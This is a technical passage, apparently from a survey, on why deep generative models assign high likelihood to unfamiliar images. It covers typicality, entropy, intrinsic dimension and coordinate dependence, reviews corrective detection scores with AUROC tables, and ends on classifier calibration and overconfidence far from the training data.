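The largest improvement came from changing the input. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained Real NVP on the 1,792 features it extracted. The AUROC rose from 0.060 on pixels to 0.733 on features for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.063 to 0.9999 for CelebA against SVHN. There are more than half as many features as the 3,072 pixel values, so lower dimension can hardly explain the whole improvement. EfficientNet learned from labels to tell objects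 apart, so its features give the detector information about which differences matter.

This account is the most concrete, but it is about coupling layers. It extends naturally to PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones and so also does better on smooth images. The mechanism is less clear for autoencoders and diffusion models. The account also doesn't explain why the model does not generate house numbers if they have such a high density.

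### High density where samples never fall

A probability is a density multiplied by a volume, loosely speaking, and in high dimensions the volume can overwhelm the density. Take standard Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. At distance $r$ from the origin the log-density is

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{3072}{2}\log(2\pi) - \tfrac12 r^2$$

so the origin has the highest density. But the volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows like $r^{3071}$. The product of the two peaks at a radius of about 55.4, the square root of 3,072. Samples differ from this radius by only about 0.7 on average, and fewer than one in a trillion falls within a radius of 50. The density at the origin is $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical sample, or about $10^{667}$ times. In the units used for images, that is a lead of 0.72 bits per dimension, for a point that sampling practically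 never reaches.

Information theory has a name for the region where samples do fall. The entropy of a distribution, $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]$, is the average of the negative log-density over its own samples. A sequence of $N$ points belongs to the typical set if its average log-density is within some small $\epsilon$ of the expected value:

$$\left|\,\mathcal{H}(p) + \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)\right| \le \epsilon$$

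A long sequence of independent samples almost certainly belongs to the typical set. The coordinates of a single Gaussian vector in 3,072 dimensions are independent draws, so they already form such a sequence, which is why the vector's radius varies so little.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that SVHN images have high density under a CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set. A detector should then flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. On this view, the fault may lie with the likelihood test rather than the model. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also argues that the failure of a likelihood test is not conclusive evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

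*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) supports this idea with an algorithm that searches for the images with the highest density under a diffusion model. The algorithm found blurry pictures and, at other settings, unnatural cartoons, even though the training data contained no cartoons. All of these images had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples.

Typicality in this sense is a weak requirement. A vector whose 3,072 coordinates are all exactly 1 has a radius of 55.4 and the same density as a typical sample, but nobody would take it for random noise. Flows seem to map unfamiliar images to similar vectors. Bomatter and colleagues report that the resulting noise is highly atypical in ways the likelihood does not capture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the edges of a handwritten digit were still visible in the supposed noise computed from it.

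Entropy also gives an explanation that applies to every type of model. Rearranged, the formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a data distribution $q$ and a model $p$ reads

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)] = \mathcal{H}(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term on the right measures how varied the data are, and the second measures how badly the model fits them. Kim (2026) takes this entropic view in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. Data with low entropy can have a high likelihood even when the model fits them badly.

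In measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues, a model trained on SVHN used 2.057 bits per dimension to encode house numbers, which is an upper estimate of their entropy. A model trained on CIFAR-10 used 2.389, so using the wrong model added at least 0.33 bits. The CIFAR-10 model used 3.464 bits for photographs, the kind of image it was trained on. As a rough estimate, house numbers therefore needed about 1.4 fewer bits than photographs because they are simpler, and only 0.33 more because they were unfamiliar to the model.

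The identity does not explain why the penalty is so small. A model that assigned probability only to images of animals and vehicles would have an enormous divergence from SVHN. For flows, the penalty is small because they rely on local prediction, and the rules that work on photographs also work on house numbers.

### Thin regions with almost no probability

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, object that the typical-set and entropy explanations implicitly allow the familiar and unfamiliar distributions to overlap. They find it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If so, the true CIFAR-10 density at an SVHN image of a house number is practically zero, and a good model trained on CIFAR-10 should have learned this.

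Their explanation is that the model can put a high density on a region so thin that the region holds almost no probability. They illustrate it with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one is shaped like a pancake, with a large width $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny width $\varepsilon$ in the third. The unfamiliar one is shaped like a needle, with width $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The needle has only a small share $\delta$ of the total probability. Dividing the density at the needle's centre by the density at the pancake's centre gives

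$$\frac{p(\text{needle})}{p(\text{pancake})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, the needle has ten times the density of the pancake but produces only one sample in a billion. Because the needle is such a small fraction of the total probability, the model can be close to the true distribution and still be badly wrong about the density at the needle.

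The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which one can move from it and remain in the region where the data concentrate. It is 2 on the pancake and 1 on the needle. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images lie in regions of lower intrinsic dimension than complex ones, so these regions can have high density but contain little probability. This would explain why the reversal occurs in only one direction. A model trained on simple images could not give a higher-dimensional region high density without also giving it a lot of probability, and it would then generate images from that region.

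Intrinsic dimension must be estimated from the model. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues measure how much the image changes when the noise shifts slightly along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and count the directions in which the change exceeds a cut-off. For a diffusion model, they use the directions of its denoising steps, which tend to be perpendicular to the region where data concentrate. They choose the cut-off using only the training images.

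The detector then rejects an image if its log-likelihood is below a threshold, as before, or if its intrinsic dimension is below a second threshold. The table gives the AUROC with likelihood alone and with both thresholds.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
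| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The gains are large where the unfamiliar images are clearly simpler. They are much smaller for CelebA, presumably because a portrait is not much simpler than a photograph of a truck. The AUROC there is about 0.65, which means that roughly a third of the pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image are still ranked in the wrong order.

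These numbers somewhat overstate how well the method would work for a real user. Many pairs of thresholds give the same rate of false alarms, and Kamkari and colleagues use the best pair at each rate. Finding that pair requires unfamiliar images, but a user has to fix both thresholds in advance. Choosing the best pair also means that the second threshold can never lower the score, because it can be set so low that it rejects nothing. The unchanged results for models trained on SVHN are therefore not evidence that adding the second threshold is harmless in practice. Still, the jump from 0.063 to 0.936 is far too large to come from this choice of thresholds alone, and scatterplots for the flow trained on FashionMNIST show digits with higher likelihoods and lower intrinsic dimensions than clothing, as the theory predicts.

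The geometry explains how a thin region can have high density but yield no samples, but not why images of house numbers fall in that region, which would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. Kamkari and colleagues account for this with the finding that flows learn local pixel patterns, and they suppose that other models do something similar.

Kamkari and colleagues also found that images generated by a model almost always have lower likelihoods under that model than both the training images and the unfamiliar ones. This held even for a model trained on MNIST, which had seemed to behave well. They take this as evidence against an earlier theory that unfamiliar images get high likelihoods because models are poorly fitted, since likelihood fails to separate unfamiliar images even from the model's own samples. But the result could also support that theory. If a model matched the training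 distribution exactly, its samples would have the same likelihoods as real images, so their lower likelihoods are a sign of misfit.

### Perfect densities and the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even if the model's density were exactly right, low density would not identify the unusual inputs, because a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

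Suppose a waiting time of $x$ minutes has density $p(x) = e^{-x}$. A wait of 0.01 minutes has density 0.990 and a wait of 2 minutes has density 0.135, so the longer wait looks about seven times as unusual. If we instead record the logarithm of the wait, $y = \log x$, the change-of-variables formula gives $y$ the density $x\,e^{-x}$. The density is then 0.0099 for the shorter wait and 0.271 for the longer one, so the shorter wait looks more unusual, even though the waits themselves haven't changed.

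| Wait (minutes) | Density in minutes | Density in log-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.271 |

The shorter wait now looks about 27 times as unusual as the longer one because taking logarithms spreads out the short waits and pushes the long ones together. The waits and their probabilities haven't changed. For example, the chance of waiting between 1.9 and 2.1 minutes is the same on both scales.

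Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a detector flags an input as anomalous should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions of the input it uses. Density-based detectors violate this principle. Replacing each coordinate with its percentile, given the coordinates before it, makes the data uniform. Every input then has density 1, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can tell any two inputs apart. A different transformation, which need change only one coordinate, can give the densities almost any ranking one chooses.

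Requiring a standard distribution, such as the Gaussian noise of a flow, doesn't help either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is a continuous, invertible transformation that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The transformation twists a small region around the two points.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even if nobody scrambles pixel values on purpose, those values already result from many choices made without anomaly detection in mind. These include the sensor's response to colour, high-dynamic-range processing and the shrinking of photographs to 32 by 32 pixels.

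They also built an example that needs no transformation, an image of 15,625 random pixels, nearly all close to black. About one in a thousand is white, a share that fits the densities in the paper, and one in ten thousand is a certain dark grey. The white pixels occupy a range of colours a thousand times smaller than the near-black ones, so the two groups have equal densities. A perfect density model therefore flags only the grey pixels, which are hard to see, and misses the white ones, which most viewers would pick out.

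The argument shows that no guarantee is possible without further assumptions, but it is less useful for explaining the experiments. The image models all use the same pixel coordinates, and their errors consistently favour smooth images, which a general point about coordinates does not predict. Kamkari and colleagues also reject the argument's premise that the training distribution has some density everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either collection makes the two overlap. Intrinsic dimension has an advantage here because a smooth invertible transformation does not change it, although estimates of it that rely on a numerical cut-off can still change.

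What assumption would make density the right score? Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give one. Let $P_I$ be the density of familiar inputs and $P_O$ the density of unfamiliar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, the best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{P_O(x)}{P_I(x)}$$

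At every false-alarm rate, ranking inputs by the ratio $r$ catches the largest possible share of unfamiliar inputs. If unfamiliar inputs are uniform over the space, $P_O$ is constant and ranking by $r$ is the same as ranking by low $P_I$, so density gives the highest AUROC any detector can achieve. Changing coordinates does not change the ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor.

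The assumption matters a great deal, because data that are uniform in one set of coordinates are not uniform in another. If unfamiliar waits are spread evenly over minutes, up to some maximum, the 2-minute wait is more suspicious than the 0.01-minute wait. The ranking reverses if they are spread evenly over log-minutes, so that as many fall between 0.001 and 0.01 minutes as between 1 and 10. Each ranking in the table is optimal under its own assumption, and we cannot tell from the familiar data which assumption is true.

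The assumption is wrong for pixels. An image drawn uniformly from pixel space is random static, which Glow and PixelCNN++ detected with an AUROC of 1.000. House numbers, digits and faces occupy a tiny, highly structured part of that space, so the optimality result does not cover them. The result also applies to the true density of familiar inputs, which a trained model only approximates.

Järve and colleagues accepted that the results depend on the space in which density is measured, and then tested densities of a classifier's features instead of pixels. They conjectured that some transformation can always make the unfamiliar data uniform, but left this for future work. The percentile construction would provide such a transformation if the distribution of the unfamiliar data were known and had positive density throughout a convex region. But anyone who knew that distribution could compute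 the ratio directly.

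## Attempts to repair likelihood as a test of familiarity

The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio between the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but nobody knows the density of unfamiliar inputs in advance. Researchers have tried to derive better scores from the familiar density or to find a substitute for the unfamiliar one. Most of the scores they proposed between 2018 and 2020 work well on the case that prompted them, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but several make detection worse on other datasets.

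### Likelihoods far from the average

If unfamiliar images can have likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, an obvious remedy is to measure how far a likelihood lies from its usual value. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick and three colleagues turned this idea into a test for a batch of $M$ images. The test statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)\;-\;\hat{\mathcal{H}}\right|$$

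where $\hat{\mathcal{H}}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, which serves as an estimate of the model's entropy. To set the threshold, they drew 50 random batches from 5,000 held-out familiar images, computed $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and took the 99th percentile. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged when the model was Glow.

| Trained on | Images in the batch | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
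|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Batches help because averaging over $M$ images shrinks the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$ without changing the gap between the two averages. But the whole batch has to come from the unfamiliar source. One house number in a batch with nine photographs moves the average by only a tenth of the gap. A detector that screens a classifier's inputs also usually has to assess them one at a time.

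The test's designers found that it can also fail when a model assigns similar likelihoods to familiar and unfamiliar data. A Glow trained on CelebA gave portraits, CIFAR-10 images and CIFAR-100 images log-likelihoods whose distributions peaked at nearly the same value. The CIFAR average was closer to the training average than that of CelebA's own test portraits, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR images would have rejected the portraits too. Larger batches can't help when the averages coincide. The test also failed with a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and tested on NotMNIST, a collection of letters, where it flagged 1% of batches of 25 letters and 5% of batches of clothing. The typicality paper calls this limitation seemingly worse than the original reversal, which seems right because a reversed score still carries information. For CelebA, the overlap was less pronounced with PixelCNN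 and a variational autoencoder, so it depends on the model as well as the data.

*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) applies the typicality test to single images with a much better density model. The model is a diffusion model that works from a coarse version of the image to finer ones, using a wavelet transform that keeps the likelihood computable. It achieved 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.35 for the original Glow. Its AUROC against SVHN was 0.74, compared with 0.53 for an earlier diffusion model and 0.46 for the original typicality test. This is real progress, but the test still puts about a quarter of the pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images in the wrong order.

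### Subtracting a background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assumed that an input consists of a background part $x_B$, which follows general statistics, and an independent semantic part $x_S$, which is specific to the training data. They trained one model $p_\theta$ on the training data and a background model $p_{\theta_0}$ on randomly perturbed copies. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the perturbations should harm the background less than the foreground. The score is the log-likelihood under the first model minus that under the second. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels:

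$$\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x) \;\approx\; \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

Something else cancels as well. Averaged over an unfamiliar distribution $q$, the score equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy of $q$, which gave simple images their advantage, no longer appears. Unfamiliar images now get a low score if the background model fits them better than the main model. The background model is in effect a guess at the density of unfamiliar inputs, and the score is only as good as that guess. The score also depends on adding the right amount of perturbation, which is hard to choose without unfamiliar data to test it on.

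The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues applies the same idea with a background model that takes less compute. A general-purpose image compressor such as PNG uses few bits for a plain image and many for a cluttered one. The corrected score is the number of bits the generative model uses minus the number the compressor uses, so a plain image no longer looks familiar merely because it is easy to encode.

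Choi and colleagues used an ensemble instead. Their score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, is the average log-likelihood over several separately trained models minus its variance across them, which they expected to be larger for unfamiliar images. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result. With five Glow models, the scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or were higher, and neither a different optimiser nor early stopping changed this.

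Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed likelihood regret for variational autoencoders in 2020. It measures how much an image's likelihood bound rises when one optimises the encoder's output for that image alone. A trained encoder's output should already be close to optimal for familiar images, so a large rise suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The method requires a separate optimisation for every input.

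In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), Kim and Yoon tested several of the older scores with one flow, ResFlow, this time on single images. ResFlow has no coupling layers but still shows the reversal on SVHN. The table gives the AUROC for six of the ten dataset pairs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Background ratio | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
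| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.794 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.625 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 0.574 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.881 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 0.341 |

All three corrections fix the failure on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but none is reliable unless the kind of unfamiliar data is known in advance. The background ratio and the complexity correction do badly on the last pair, which plain likelihood separated almost perfectly. Typicality falls below chance on portraits, because their likelihoods under the CIFAR-10 model tend to lie closer to the average than those of CIFAR-10's own images. Its 0.887 on SVHN is far above the 0.46 that Li and colleagues list for the original test, so the choice of model seems to matter about as much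 as the choice of score.

### Adding noise to the image

Kim and Yoon's own method changes the image instead of the score. House numbers have a high likelihood because their entropy is low, and noise raises entropy. In a preliminary experiment, they added Gaussian noise to the house numbers only. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA then separated them almost perfectly once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). Lu and colleagues reversed the CIFAR-10 ranking in much the same way.

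In practice, one doesn't know which images should get the noise, so Kim and Yoon add a second network, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store the features it extracts from every training image. For a new image, $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored set, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$ to the image and uses the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score. Images unlike anything in the training data get the most noise, so their likelihood falls the most.

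The AUROC was between 0.921 and 1.000 on all ten dataset pairs. The similarity $\lambda$ alone, without a flow, did at least as well on nine of them. A variant that scored only the noise, without the image, worked about as well. Kim and Yoon take this as a sign that entropy matters more than content in how a flow ranks images. A simpler explanation is that the likelihood of pure noise depends almost entirely on the size of the noise, so the score is the similarity in another form.

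Kim and Yoon argue that the flow helps when similarity is a weak signal, but do not claim to beat similarity in general. To show this, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that gave an AUROC of only 0.76, and the combined score of a flow trained on SVHN then reached 0.816 against CIFAR-10. But the likelihood of such a flow had scored 0.997 on the same pair by itself. The random numbers had evidently destroyed most of the information in the likelihood, so the experiment only weakly supports combining likelihood with similarity.

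### Looking inside the model

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) object in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the earlier scores use only one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood of the whole input. They work with probabilistic circuits, which build a complicated distribution out of simple ones. The lowest nodes are distributions of single variables. Above them, product nodes multiply the distributions of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same group. Every node therefore has its own likelihood for the variables beneath it.

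The method records the likelihoods at a chosen set of nodes as a vector $L(x)$ and averages it over a batch of $T$ cases. The test statistic is the distance between this average and the average expected under the circuit. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is approximately

$$\tau_\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{T} + \frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{T}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^2)}}$$

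where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $L(x)$ and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the corresponding quantile of a standard Gaussian, 1.645 for a rate of 5%. The first term is the squared distance that chance alone produces on average, and the second is a margin for its variation. The structure of a suitable circuit allows an exact calculation of $\Sigma$ and the expected average, so the test needs no held-out data.

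Bhumika K and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets with $\alpha = 0.05$. They trained each circuit on one class and treated every other class as unfamiliar.

| Cases per batch | False alarms, circuit's own samples | False alarms, real data | Detection | Detection, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.716 | 0.352 |
| 100 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.987 | 0.608 |
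| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.178 | 1.000 | 0.851 |

On single cases the test is useless here, since it flags unfamiliar rows about as often as familiar ones. It does much better on batches, but the comparison favors it because the typicality test estimated its reference value from only as many samples as the batch contained, even though the circuit could have supplied any number. Its advantage in small batches is also uncertain, because what appears to be the same version of the method detected only 36.9% of the batches of ten in a separate comparison of node types.

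The column for real data shows a more basic problem. The 5% rate roughly holds for data drawn from the circuit, but real data never follow the circuit exactly, and a large enough batch exposes the difference. For full-resolution handwritten digits, which are harder to model than tables, the false-alarm rate reached 0.823 in batches of 1,000. The test then detects the model's misfit rather than any change in the data.

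The approach can also locate a shift. When the circuit was trained on zeros and the batch contained eights, the nodes with the largest discrepancies covered the middle of the image, where an eight has a stroke that a zero lacks.

### Density in a classifier's features

Kirichenko and colleagues had greatly improved a flow's detection by replacing pixels with features from a classifier. Järve and colleagues tested whether a stronger density model would make this approach competitive. They passed the images through ResNet-18, a classifier trained on the familiar images and their labels, and trained a diffusion model on the features from its next-to-last layer. The deterministic version of the diffusion model's reverse process gives a log-likelihood that is exact up to numerical error.

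The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and 0.731 with the roles reversed. These pairs are hard because both collections contain small photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday things, and pixel likelihoods separate them at close to chance. Glow's pixel likelihood had scored 0.083 on SVHN because it usually rated SVHN images as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 feature density corrected this reversal, with an average AUROC of 0.933 over three runs.

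The density was less impressive when compared with simpler methods that used the same features. The next table gives the average AUROC on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. "Nearest neighbours" is a score based on the distance to the closest training features.

| Trained on | Diffusion density | Single Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
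| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 |

On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the diffusion density was barely better than guessing. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or needed more training. They may be right, but a user with only familiar data would have had no direct sign of the failure.

### Does a better density make a better detector?

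*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that we should expect such failures, because the probability that $x$ is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$, which $p(x)$ alone does not determine. It gives an example in which a worse density model is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose familiar numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and unfamiliar numbers follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model with the correct mean flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model with mean −10 describes the familiar numbers terribly, but it assigns the lowest density to the largest numbers, so the AUROC rises to 0.921, practically the best any detector can do here.

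The improvement depends on the unfamiliar numbers being on the right. If their mean were −2, the displaced model would score 0.079, while the correct one would still score 0.855. So the example proves that a model can fit worse and still detect unfamiliar numbers better, but it gives no reason to prefer models that fit badly.

The paper also found the effect in real data. It fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of ImageNet photographs, then worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix towards the identity. Detection of images from unseen classes steadily improved. Among Real NVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, detection of CIFAR-10 images eventually worsened as the likelihood they assigned to portraits rose.

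Järve and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the strongest density model usually detected unfamiliar inputs best, but their ImageNet-200 results agreed, with a single Gaussian detecting best. They also proved that the true density is the optimal score if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. The two positions are compatible because whether a better fit helps depends on where the unfamiliar inputs fall, which cannot be determined from familiar data.

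The 2025 critique extends the objection to typicality. For Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, the distance from the origin and the average of the coordinates are both nearly constant. A test of distance rejects a vector of zeros but accepts a vector of ones, whose average is about 55 standard deviations too high, while a test of the average does the reverse. Testing both would still leave endless other properties unchecked, and the theory of typical sets uses the distance only because it starts from the density.

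The level of detail can also make density a misleading test of familiarity. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate density makes every dog look more unusual than every cat, which doesn't help to detect a horse. The critique recommends modelling a coarser description that keeps only the differences that matter to the user.

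A classifier's features are a coarser description, but they may omit the differences needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The critique reports that when a network was trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a standard distance score based on the features had an AUROC of 0.537. No density model can recover a difference that the features have lost. Larger networks trained on more data lose less, but for images from unseen ImageNet classes, even the largest one tested left an error of over 5% that no score based on its features could remove.

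### Error rates and outcomes

Even with a good AUROC, a threshold must still be chosen. In the experiments of Järve and colleagues, the feature density had an average AUROC of about 0.86 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but a threshold that classified 95% of one dataset correctly misclassified 63% of the other. Held-out familiar data can be used to set the false-alarm rate, as in the typicality test, and conformal p-values turn this into a guarantee. The rate of missed unfamiliar inputs can't be set this way, because it depends on a distribution that nobody has sampled.

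These scores also don't involve the outcome $y$, which can be obvious for an unfamiliar input and uncertain for a familiar one. A doctor reading a scan needs a list of plausible diagnoses and needs to know how often such lists include the right one, and $p(x)$ determines neither.

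## Overconfident predictions from deep probabilistic models

A list of plausible diagnoses has to come from the predictive distribution $p(y \mid x)$. Classifiers output its probabilities directly, and a conditional generative model can supply them for more complicated outcomes, such as a pedestrian's future path. These probabilities can be wrong even on inputs just like the training data.

### Confidence and accuracy

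Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared classifiers' confidence, meaning the probability of the top label, with their accuracy. If $\hat Y$ is the predicted label and $\hat P$ its confidence, perfect calibration requires

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

so about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. Hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so Guo and colleagues sorted the $n$ test predictions into 15 bins $B_m$ of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

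$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4.85%. ResNet-110, a much more accurate network with 110 layers, was overconfident and had a calibration error of 16.53%. Most of the other networks had calibration errors between 4% and 10%.

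Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider and as they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have proved the cause, but their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities towards 1. In one run, this phase of training reduced the test error on CIFAR-100 from 29% to 27% while making the probabilities worse. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* that a network that overfits overestimates the likelihood of its training data, so its probabilities are too extreme for new data from the same distribution.

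Temperature scaling corrects much of this with a single number. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by a constant $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are only two labels and their scores differ by 4, the top label has a probability of 0.98 at $T=1$ and 0.88 at $T=2$. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues chose $T$ to maximise the likelihood of held-out labels, which reduced ResNet-110's calibration error to 1.26%. The correction does not always work so well. In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured a calibration error of 8.79% for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 before temperature scaling and 3.62% after.

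### Confidence far from the training data

Held-out labels from the training distribution can't correct a model's confidence on every input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers, which are very common, become almost certain of some label as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction.

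The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the path cannot return to a region after leaving it, and it must eventually stay in one region for good. There the score of label $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. If label $k$ has the largest $v_k^\top x$, its probability is

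$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{\,\alpha (v_l - v_k)^\top x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}$$

Every $(v_l - v_k)^\top x$ is negative, so the exponentials vanish as $\alpha$ grows and the probability tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no two labels have the same $v$ in a region. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the scores by $T$ only means that inputs must be further out to reach the same confidence.

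Hein and colleagues also analysed a type of network that avoids this overconfidence. Its scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. At inputs far from every training point, all the scores are close to zero, so the labels have nearly equal probabilities.

The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have a limited range. But when Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a constant, a CIFAR-10 classifier typically reached 99.9% confidence when the constant was about 8. After they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

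They also tried to reduce overconfidence by penalising confidence during training on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them. This lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on SVHN's house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but left it at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data.

### High density and high confidence are different failures

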